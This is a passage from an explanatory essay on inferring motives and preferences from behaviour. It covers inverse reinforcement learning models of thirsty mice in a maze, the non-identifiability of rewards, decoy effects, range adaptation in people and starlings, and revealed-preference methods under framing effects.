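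In their model, the chance of switching motives depends only on the current motive, so a mouse that has drunk ten times is no more likely to lose interest in water than one that has drunk once. This contradicts any account in which drinking reduces a need. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed chances with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the animal has done. An earlier model, SWIRL, also used the animal's history, but it treated each sequence of recent places as a separate situation. In a maze with 127 places, sequences of just two places produce 127² = 16,129 situations.

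Sheng and colleagues first tested their model on a simulated agent whose hidden motive they knew. Each time the agent met a barrier, its chance of giving up and going back rose by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%. In the example they show, the network's estimates tracked the build-up of frustration. By their measure, the new model's error in recovering the agent's behaviour under the "give up" motive was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the older model, so memory improved the result only modestly for this agent.

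### Thirsty mice in the dark

Both teams then used recordings that have become a standard test for these methods. The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which mice ran freely in a branching maze, each making about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After only about ten rewards, a mouse could make a sequence of turns equivalent to choosing the correct option out of a thousand.

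The maze has 127 nodes, one of which holds a water port. Twenty mice explored it in darkness for seven hours. Ten had limited access to water beforehand, and the other ten had drunk freely. A mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Both groups of ten, analysed separately | The ten water-restricted mice |
| Recorded paths | 200 restricted, 207 unrestricted | 238, each of 500 steps |
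| What switching depends on | The current motive | The history of places and moves |
| Motives in restricted mice | "Thirsty" and "tired" | "Water", "home" and "explore" |
| Motives in unrestricted mice | "Exploring" and "tired" | Not studied |
| How they chose the number | Lowest score on a criterion that penalises extra parameters | Ease of interpretation and a claimed levelling-off in fit |

In the restricted group, a mouse following the reward map that Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty" takes the shortest route to the port. A mouse following the "tired" map returns to the entrance and stays there. Averaged over all the paths, "thirsty" was very probable at the start and "tired" gradually replaced it, and mice seldom switched back. The unrestricted group showed no water-seeking motive. Those mice wandered, then soon switched to "tired".

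Sheng and colleagues' map for "water" also leads to the port, and their map for "home" leads to the entrance. Under "explore", the preferred moves have no common target. SWIRL had found the same three patterns. All these models used the same recordings, and the 2023 and 2026 papers share two authors, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

#### How many motives?

Both teams measured fit by *held-out log-likelihood*. They fitted a model to most of the paths, then took the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move in the rest. Zhu and colleagues held out a fifth of the paths, while Sheng and colleagues divided theirs into five parts and held out each in turn. The 2026 model scored −0.65 and SWIRL −0.73. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52 and 48 per cent respectively, compared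 with 25 per cent for random guessing among four possible moves.

Adding a motive to a model almost always improves its fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu and colleagues tried one to four motives and compared the models using the *Bayesian information criterion*, which penalizes a model for every parameter. Each extra motive adds 127 × 4 = 508 reward parameters. Two motives gave the best balance between fit and number of parameters in both groups.

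Sheng and colleagues chose three. They argue that the task involves two obvious goals, water and home, plus exploration, and that the fit levels off from four motives onwards. Their own figures show it still improving:

| Number of motives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

The gains shrink after three motives but do not stop. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere, and say that adding motives beyond the true number breaks the paths into fragments that nobody can name. That is a sensible reason to prefer a simple description. But if researchers stop adding motives when they can't name the next one, then having a name for every motive is not evidence that the mice have those motives.

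The held-out scores may be too high. The network that estimates the mouse's current motive takes the mouse's current move as part of its input. If Sheng and colleagues computed the scores with the same input, the model's predictions relied partly on the moves they were meant to predict. With four motives that each favour a different move, the network could choose the motive that matches the move and score almost perfectly without predicting anything. This would also help explain why the fit keeps improving as the number of motives grows.

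#### Was the thirsty mouse thirsty?

Neither team compared the motives it inferred with a bodily measure such as the mouse's weight or the concentration of its blood, which researchers used to track thirst in monkeys. Zhu and colleagues defend their labels by saying the results fit intuition. Sheng and colleagues show that changes in motive coincide with visits to the port and the entrance, but those visits are part of the behaviour from which they inferred the motives.

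The best evidence for the label "thirsty" is that, of the two groups of mice, only the one whose water the experimenters restricted showed a water-seeking motive. This supports the claim that thirst makes a mouse seek water, but it does not show that a particular mouse stopped being thirsty at the moment the model switches its label to "tired".

The 90-second limit suggests another explanation for those switches. A mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by waiting at the port, so it has a reason to leave even if it is as thirsty as before. Both models define a situation only by position in the maze, and each motive's rewards depend only on position and move, so a change in water availability can show up only as a change of motive. The switches may therefore reflect a change in context, in the sense used for the guest and the fruit basket, rather than a change in the animal's internal state.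 An analyst could check by adding the time since the last drink to the description of each situation and seeing how many switches remain.

It is also unclear whether motives switch abruptly or change gradually. In an earlier method by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, several reward maps are active at once and their weights drift smoothly. Zhu and colleagues' method predicted the mice's moves better, and they concluded that abrupt switching may be the better description. But their method also did better in a simulated test where both methods had only a single fixed reward, so some of its advantage probably comes from fitting rewards better, not from modelling switches. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object that hard divisions create artificial boundaries, and represent behaviour as a changing blend of components. A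 blend seems more natural for thirst, since a mouse can be fairly thirsty and fairly tired at the same time.

### Assuming that motives change rarely

If the reward may change at every step, the ambiguity becomes much worse. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result that, whatever value the analyst assigns to each situation at each moment, some rewards make the observed behaviour optimal for a noisy agent with those values. They resolve much of this ambiguity by looking for the explanation with the fewest changes in reward.

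One algorithm works backwards from the end of the record of actions. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, starts a new stretch where that function fails, and continues to the beginning. The resulting explanation provably has the fewest possible switches between reward functions. Looking for the fewest switches is useful because behaviour can change when rewards don't. A mouse with ten steps left may set out for water eight steps away, while a mouse with five steps left may not. An analyst who allowed a new reward at each step could conclude that the second mouse was less thirsty. An analyst who minimises switches will attribute the difference to the deadline if a constant reward can explain both.

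Shehab and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in a grid of 25 squares, whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps. When they gave the algorithm the agents' exact probabilities of taking each action, it found all five changes. When it had to estimate these from recorded paths, it needed an enormous number:

| Recorded paths | Changes found, on average (true number 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
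| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, the algorithm finds too few reward changes rather than too many, which is a reasonable kind of error. But the labyrinth studies had only a few hundred paths. The method also assumes that the reward changes at the same step on every path, so all the mice would have to become sated at the same time. Even when the number of changes is correct, the rewards between them remain uncertain, because more than one constant reward may fit each stretch.

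Assuming few switches suits an animal that sleeps and wakes. But if thirst falls a little with every drink, the true reward changes many times, and the simplest explanation is wrong. For such cases, Shehab and colleagues offer a second method, which assumes the reward is a blend of a few fixed maps, such as one for home and one for water, with weights that can change at every step.

### What it wants and how well it pursues it

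All these methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees the behaviour but not the planner or the reward function.

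They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof takes one line. Whatever reward we propose, we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the behaviour we saw. Several other pairs fit too. For a mouse that runs to the water port, they include these:

| What the mouse wants | How it acts on what it wants |
|---|---|
| Water | Usually takes the better route |
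| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards |
| To make exactly the turns it makes | Takes the most rewarding action at each moment |
| To avoid water | Always does what a mouse that wanted the opposite would do |

More data cannot separate these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguity between rewards A and B, which an observer can reduce by watching the agent in more environments.

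When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The programs for the second and third explanations in the table consist of the behaviour plus a line or two, so they are among the simplest that fit. The sensible explanation has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how large its biases are, so its program is probably longer.

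They admit that this last step is a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's judgment varies between occasions, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine what is irrational. Their argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The fourth explanation doesn't need the conjecture, though. Negating both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs, so wanting water and wanting to avoid it are about equally simple explanations.

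### Why a hidden state makes it worse

The theorem covers agents whose behaviour depends on their past, because the description of a situation can include the whole history. But a hidden internal state creates practical difficulties even for an analyst who rejects the absurd planners and assumes the agent is noisily rational.

Suppose a mouse turns towards the port at 90 per cent of forks in the first hour and 60 per cent in the last. With two directions to choose from, noisy rationality implies that

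log(probability of port / probability of the other way) = β · Δ,

where Δ is how much better the port is for the mouse and β, as in the simulations of depression, is how consistently it takes the better option. As there, choices reveal only the product, which falls from about 2.2 to 0.4. The mouse may have lost most of its thirst, or it may be as thirsty as ever but much more careless, with β down from 1 to about 0.18.

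An analyst who assumes that either the mouse's wants or its planner is fixed must attribute any change in behaviour to the other. But internal states such as fatigue can plausibly alter both. The labyrinth models fix the planner, since they apply the same rule of noisy rationality under every motive. If a mouse became careless, their results would therefore show a change of motive.

Another experiment in the 2023 paper shows how easily this could happen. Nine water-restricted mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed occasionally. Zhu and colleagues found that two or three motives were both reasonable, and chose three for interpretability. In one, which they called "exploitation", the mice chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. In another, "disengaged", the mice usually stayed with a spout that had just given water but chose more or less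 at random after a failure, and were right 64 per cent of the time. The model gives the disengaged mouse its own reward function, but it seems at least as natural to say that the mouse still wanted water and was paying less attention.

### How much rationality do we have to assume?

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since observation alone cannot justify these judgements, people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with enough data, a few minimal assumptions of this kind will let an observer infer the rest.

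Weak assumptions are enough to rule out some explanations of the mouse's behavior. If we assume that the mouse takes the better option more often than the worse one, we can rule out that it hates water. Alice needed the same assumption to recover Bob's preferences when he made mistakes. If we also assume that rewards belong to a few places or events, such as drinking, we can rule out that the mouse simply enjoys its exact sequence of turns.

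To separate thirst from carelessness, we could assume that carelessness affects every kind of choice, and then give the mouse other decisions unrelated to water, such as which of two routes to take to its nest. If it makes those as consistently as before, the change at the forks is probably due to thirst. If it gets worse at everything, fatigue is more likely. The assumption could be false, but it is much weaker than assuming that the mouse never becomes careless.

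The assumptions may still be slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses that inferring motives from actions always requires a model of how wants lead to actions, and that no realistic model will be completely accurate. It cites an empirical study by Chan and co-authors, which found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Researchers have also tried to learn this model from data instead of assuming one, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

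Modest assumptions can therefore make a good deal of inference possible, but different inferences need different assumptions. If we assume that an agent is right more often than wrong, we can infer that the mouse wants water. To infer how much less it wants water after an hour, we need to know that its consistency hasn't changed, or have some measure of thirst that doesn't depend on its choices. Weighing the labyrinth mice before and after a run, along with whatever they ate and excreted, would have been a start toward such a measure.

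## When choices conflict across states and contexts, is there a stable preference behind them?

An analyst who weighed the labyrinth mice might find that a mouse prefers water to home when it is thirsty and home to water when it is not. She can then report one ranking for each state, which is enough to predict what the mouse will do next. Separate rankings are not always enough for people, because an employer designing a pension scheme has to judge what the staff prefer overall, even if their choices conflict. People's choices also change with features of the situation that, unlike thirst, don't seem to affect what the options are worth.

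### A pen that sells better beside a worse pen

*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group of people a choice between 6 dollars and a nice pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2 per cent chose it, but 46 per cent took the nice pen. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. The less attractive pen is a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one alternative (the *target*, here the nice pen) but not clearly worse than the other (the *competitor*, here the money).

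Hidden moods or tastes cannot produce this result if both groups have the same mixture of them. Anyone who ranks the nice pen first on the larger menu also ranks it above the money, so she would take it from the smaller menu too. Adding the plain pen can therefore only lower the nice pen's share or leave it unchanged. This is the principle of regularity, which the starlings seemed to violate when their hunger differed between menus. A similar difference between groups could explain the result here only if the people who saw the plain pen happened to be fonder of pens than those who didn't.

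*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a decoy can reverse a choice even when the chooser's tastes are fixed, if the chooser ranks the options on each attribute separately and then combines the ranks. Suppose a tenant compares flats by size and location. On each attribute, a flat gets one point for every other flat it beats, and she weights size at 0.4 and location at 0.6. Flat X is larger and flat Y is better located. The decoy, Z, is slightly smaller and slightly worse located than X, but larger than Y.

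| | Points for size | Points for location | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X and Y only* | | | |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | **0.6** |
| *X, Y and Z* | | | |
| X | 2 | 1 | **1.4** |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

She chooses Y from the two flats and X from the three, although her weights and her ranking on each attribute stay the same. An analyst could call the weights and rankings stable, but whether she prefers X or Y would still depend on the menu.

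### How well do decoy effects replicate?

Researchers have reported attraction effects for many goods and in monkeys, frogs and slime moulds, though hunger may explain some of the animal results. Other attempts to find the effect have repeatedly failed. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to settle when it occurs by fixing their methods in advance and recruiting 2,293 people online. Participants chose between descriptions of goods such as laptops and paper towels. The layout, the order of the options and the use of numbers or bar graphs varied between questions or participants. The effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor.

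The effect was stronger with numbers than with graphs, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. This suggests that the effect depends on people noticing that the decoy is worse than the target. The effect was also significant in 20 combinations for two products that had shown strong effects in an earlier experiment, but in only 11 for three new products, although there were more choices to analyse for the new ones.

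Most of the failures to find a decoy effect involve more natural choices. Hasan and colleagues describe experiments in which Shane Frederick and co-authors showed people pictures of apples and oranges, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. The decoy had no detectable effect. Other researchers found no effect when people chose between films by title, though some have found one with physical objects. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no decoy effect in choices between lotteries, even though almost nobody picked the inferior lottery.

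An average can also hide differences between people. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target an average of 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the decoy had no effect, but individual rates ranged from 38 to 68 per cent. Seven people differed significantly from 50 per cent, when about two would by chance alone, and two of the seven favoured the competitor. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, found that decoys reliably change the target's share relative to the competitor's. That finding is weaker evidence against fixed preferences than the pens provide, because the target's relative share can rise without violating regularity if the decoy mostly draws people away from the competitor.

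Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain. They picked pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, that sold about equally well overall. They inferred which other wines were on offer from what customers bought in the same shop on the same day. When the cheaper wine of a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average alternative, its estimated share of the pair's sales was about 52 per cent. When the better-rated wine beat the average alternative on both counts, the cheaper wine's estimated share was about 49 per cent. The effect was much weaker among customers who bought wine often.

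Shops choose their stock to suit their customers, which could produce a shift of this size without any decoy effect. Even if the decoy effect caused the whole shift, it is small, and far smaller than the shift associated with hunger in the office workers' snack orders. The laboratory results show that a menu can influence what people choose, but not that most everyday choices depend on the menu.

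### The company an option kept during learning

A context can also affect an agent's choices long after the agent has left it. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 60 people, who learned by trial and error which of two symbols was better. In some pairs a symbol could win 1 euro, and in others 10 cents. The better symbol in each pair won 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. Other pairs involved losses of the same sizes.

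Participants then chose between symbols from different pairs. The better symbol of a 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of a 1-euro pair was worth 25 cents. Yet participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71 per cent of the comparisons that included it, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41 per cent. They also chose the 7.5-cent symbol more often when the two were paired directly.

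The model that best fitted these choices mixes two measures of success. One is the money won, and the other counts any win as 1, whatever the amount. The average participant gave them about equal weight, so the values come to

better 10-cent symbol: 0.5 × 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.41

worse 1-euro symbol: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25.

Any weight above about 0.26 on the second measure reverses the order. People partly rescale rewards to the range they have met in each setting, which Bavard and colleagues call *range adaptation*. This helps during learning, because a difference of a few cents is easier to notice on a smaller scale. Participants who rescaled more did better with the 10-cent pairs, but worse when comparing symbols across pairs.

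Starlings make a similar mistake. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, trained birds on four symbols that each led to the same amount of food after a delay. In one setting, the delay was 5 seconds for symbol A and 10 seconds for B. In another, it was 10 seconds for C and 20 seconds for D. The birds saw only one symbol at a time during training, so they did not choose between them.

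When the researchers later offered B and C together, the seven birds they analysed chose C 69.7 per cent of the time. Both meant a 10-second wait, but C had been the better option in its setting, while B had been the worse option in its own. The birds remembered the delays, because on occasional trials without food they pecked fastest at about 10 seconds for both symbols, when the food was due. Hunger is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers adjusted the pauses between trials to keep the rate of feeding equal in the two settings.

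The actual delay still mattered. When the birds chose between A and C, each the better option in its setting, they took C only 19.8 per cent of the time. In a related experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues review, starlings were indifferent between a 10-second option that had been the worse of its pair and a 14-second option that had been the better of its pair, so having been the better option made up for about 4 seconds of extra delay.

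### Does a preference exist before the choice?

Many psychologists, following Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, think that people often construct a preference when they have to choose, by comparing the options in front of them. If so, the preference an analyst looks for behind a choice may not have existed until the person was asked to choose. Kacelnik and colleagues disagree, at least for laboratory animals, whose choices they think only express values stored during learning.

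Their evidence comes partly from how long a starling hesitates before pecking a symbol that appears alone. It pecks sooner at options it values more. In their model, when two symbols appear together, each triggers the response time it would trigger alone, and the bird pecks the symbol with the shorter time. The bird doesn't compare the options' features. Using only response times to single symbols, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the birds would choose C over B 70.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. Their prediction for A and C was much less accurate. They predicted that the birds would choose C 37.9 per cent of the time, but the observed figure was 19.8 per cent.

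The model also implies that a bird should respond slightly faster when it has a choice, because the slower of the two responses never happens. If the bird had to weigh the options first, it should respond more slowly. The experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues review found either faster responses or no difference.

However, these animals had long experience of each option. Kacelnik and colleagues acknowledge that people who read descriptions of unfamiliar options may have to reason about them when they choose. The people who chose between money and pens were probably closer to that situation, and a decoy they first saw when choosing cannot have affected what they had learned earlier. Bavard's participants, by contrast, learned from experience, and a model that rescales rewards during learning fitted their choices better than one that rescales them at the moment of choice. The decoy effect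 was also weak among frequent wine buyers, who may rely on bottles they remember instead of comparing labels. Together, these results suggest that people construct some preferences when they choose and retrieve others from memory.

A retrieved preference is not necessarily a better guide to what is good for the agent. The starlings' preference for C was stable enough to predict, but choosing C brought them no extra food and no shorter wait.

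### One attitude to risk or several?

A person with a single, fixed attitude to risk should show it in all their financial decisions. Economists often assume such an attitude when they estimate risk aversion in one setting and apply the estimate in another, whereas many psychologists think choices in different settings have little in common. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues tested the two views using employees' real choices about five kinds of insurance, including health and disability, and about how to invest their pension savings.

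Part of the study tests only whether people keep their *rank* from one kind of choice to another. For example, Ana keeps her rank if she buys more health cover than most of her colleagues and also more disability cover. People can keep their rank even if everyone is more cautious about health than about income. According to an earlier version of the paper, *How general are risk preferences?*, people do keep their rank to a substantial degree, and choices in some kinds of insurance help to predict choices in others. The link between insurance and pension investments was considerably weaker.

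A stricter test is whether one attitude to risk can explain the actual level of cover a person chose in every domain. By this standard, up to 30 per cent of the employees may have been consistent across all six domains. The rest may have misjudged the chance of illness, kept an old policy out of inertia, or valued money differently in sickness and in health, so they do not necessarily have several attitudes to risk.

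Liang suggests a way to separate real differences in preference from mistakes. If Ana is cautious about health and bold about investments because she has two preferences, she should show the same pattern when she chooses again the next year, whereas random mistakes should change from year to year. But a persistent false belief could also produce the same pattern every year, so a stable pattern doesn't always reflect a difference in preference.

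### Keeping only the comparisons that never conflict

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to evaluate options for someone whose choices conflict. Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chose y when x was available, in any condition the analyst observed. The analyst does not need to know why her choices vary.

Suppose Ana's canteen serves steak, salad and a stale roll. When she is hungry, she ranks them in that order. When she is sated, she ranks salad first, then steak, then the roll. The rule ranks steak and salad above the roll, because she never takes the roll when she can have either of them. It doesn't rank steak against salad, so the canteen can't use it to decide which of the two to drop.

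The ranking can never be circular. If it placed x above y, y above z and z above x, Ana could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because she never takes an item when one ranked above it is available. The diner's circular choices therefore cause no contradiction. If she faced every pair at every stage of the meal, the rule would leave lamb, ice cream and coffee unranked.

The drawback of this caution is that further observations of the same options can remove a ranking but never restore one. If Ana once picks up the stale roll because she is reading her phone, the roll no longer ranks below steak. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood what was on offer. This can exclude the choice Ana made while reading her phone, but not the choices she makes when hungry, because she still knows what steak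 and salad are.

The analyst can also apply the rule separately to the choices Ana makes when hungry and when sated. She then gets two rankings, each free of conflicts caused by the menu's wording or the order of the dishes. But this amounts to redescribing the outcomes, and she can say what Ana prefers only if she knows how hungry Ana is.

### Counting the people whom the frame does not move

Applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires knowing what each person would choose under different conditions, but analysts usually see each person choose only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what analysts can learn from such data. They define a *frame* as a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but not what they prefer, such as which option is the default.

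Suppose an employer randomly gives new staff one of two forms. One enrols them in a pension scheme unless they opt out, and 70 per cent stay in. The other enrols them only if they opt in, and 40 per cent join. If making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, anyone who opts in would also stay in if enrolled automatically. So 40 per cent of the staff would choose the pension under either form. By the same reasoning, the 30 per cent who opt out of automatic enrolment would not join under the other form. The remaining 30 per cent go along with whichever default they get.

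Of the 70 per cent who choose consistently, the share who prefer the pension is

40 / (40 + 30) = 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

The employer can work this out without knowing which of the automatically enrolled staff actually want to be there. The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option a person prefers.
- The two groups are alike apart from the form, which random assignment ensures on average.
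- People who would choose the same option under both forms prefer that option. This fails if they make the same mistake both times, for instance by underestimating how long they will live.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The last assumption matters more than it may seem. Suppose 10 per cent of staff always choose the pension, 30 per cent never do, 30 per cent choose it only when it is the default, and 30 per cent choose it only when it is not the default. Then 40 per cent choose the pension under each form. But if everyone who chooses inconsistently prefers the pension, 70 per cent of staff prefer it, even though a majority turn it down under each form.

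Even with all four assumptions, the 4/7 applies only to the consistent choosers. In the original example, the share of *all* staff who prefer the pension could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, depending on what the people who follow the default want. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics. Suppose half the staff expect to stay with the firm and half expect to leave soon:

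| | Join if they must opt in | Stay in if enrolled automatically | Choose consistently | Share of consistent choosers who prefer the pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to stay | 55% | 95% | 60% | 92% |
| Expect to leave | 25% | 45% | 80% | 31% |
| All staff | 40% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

Staff who expect to stay are more likely both to want the pension and to follow the default, so they are under-represented among the consistent choosers. If those who follow the default have the same preferences as the others in their row, about 61 per cent of all staff prefer the pension. Goldin and Reck found a similar pattern in real pension records. Employees more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer enrolment, while those likely to leave within two years disproportionately preferred to stay out.

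Another method uses something that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they want, such as time pressure. Suppose the figures above come from staff who filled in the form in a hurry. Among similar staff with plenty of time, 48 per cent join when they have to opt in and 68 per cent stay in when enrolled automatically. This means 48 per cent would choose the pension under either default and 32 per cent would refuse it under either, compared with 40 and 30 per cent of the hurried staff. If haste only turns consistent choosers into followers of the default, it affects 10 per cent of staff, eight in ten of whom prefer the pension.

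The arithmetic would be the same if 70 per cent of diners chose steak when hungry and 40 per cent when full. But Goldin and Reck would not automatically count hunger as a frame. In their example, someone chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. Her preference has changed with the season, so there is no framing effect to remove. Before using the method, the analyst has to decide whether hunger is more like the season or the default, and check that it pushes everyone the same way. That is doubtful for gambling, where Levy and colleagues thought hunger made cautious people bolder and bold people more cautious.

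### Does everyone have an inner preference?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised economists for trying to "purify" preferences by removing the effects of psychology. In their view, this treats a person as a psychological shell with a perfectly rational agent trapped inside, whose preferences do not depend on context. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

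Suppose Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what cake and fruit are and has not miscalculated anything, though an economist may want to call one of these choices a mistake. Seeing the cake first makes him want it more. Even if he had perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning, his desires might depend on what he saw first, because they never came from faulty reasoning.

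If Infante and his co-authors are right, there may be no fact about whether the people who follow a default prefer the pension. Goldin and Reck's 4/7 would still describe the consistent choosers, but the estimate of 61 per cent for all staff would attribute preferences to people who have none. Similarly, the tenant who compares flats by rank applies her weights without error but has no preference between X and Y that holds on every menu.

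Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's choices for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If someone drinks bleach because she thinks it is water, we can say what she would have preferred without any theory of her inner self. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids the objection differently, by only summarising choices and leaving options unranked where those choices conflict. Goldin and Reck define a preference by how far an option furthers the person's objectives, "whatever those may be". An employee may want enough money to live on at 75 even if she has never compared pension schemes, and one scheme may serve that aim better than another.

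This last reply works better for pensions than for cake. Joe may have no aim beyond enjoying his lunch, and what he would enjoy may depend on what he has just seen. Sugden proposes judging institutions by the opportunities they give people instead of how well they satisfy a stable preference. A canteen that serves both steak and salad lets Ana have whichever she wants on the day. But some food has to be at the front of the counter, and a pension form has to have some default. People have the same opportunities whichever is chosen, so Sugden's standard gives no reason to choose one over another.

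### Is hunger a distortion or a reason?

The best case for treating hunger as a distortion comes from choices whose results arrive after the hunger has gone. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, 42 per cent of hungry workers and 26 per cent of sated ones ordered an unhealthy snack for after lunch the next week. Both groups would be in the same state when they received the snack, so their hunger when ordering, like a default, was not a reason to want something different. If the groups were otherwise alike and hunger only ever pushed people towards unhealthy snacks, 26 per cent would order one whether hungry or sated, 58 per cent would not order one in either state, and 16 per cent would order one only when hungry.

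Here, unlike with the pension forms, the analyst also has grounds for trusting one choice over the other, because the workers who had eaten ordered in roughly the state in which they would receive the snack. Past hunger can mislead in the same way. The starlings that accepted a longer wait for food they had first encountered when hungry gained nothing by waiting, because the food was the same.

The case for respecting hunger is strongest when the choice is about what to eat now. Food does more for a hungry animal than for a full one, so a preference that didn't change with hunger would serve the animal badly. When Robinson and Berridge's rats ran short of sodium, they rushed to a lever they had learned to associate with disgusting salt. An analyst who corrected for this by asking what the rats would want if they had plenty of sodium would recommend keeping salt from animals that needed it.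 There is also no neutral condition to correct towards, since being sated is an internal state too. The diner could likewise learn that hunger made her want lamb and still have no reason to change her mind.

So hunger can be a good reason for Ana's choice when she orders dinner for tonight but distort her choice when she orders lunch for next week, depending on whether she will still be hungry when she gets the food. This test does not settle every case. Suppose Ana is on a diet and, after a large lunch, books a restaurant that serves no steak. By evening she is hungry and wants to go somewhere else. Both choices concern the same meal, which she will eat hungry. Her hunger may be making her neglect her health, but after lunch she may also have underestimated how much she would want the steak. If she still thinks, while hungry, that the booking was wise, there is a good case for holding her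 to it. If she now thinks it was a mistake, and changes her mind again after every meal, her choices give no reason to favour either judgement.
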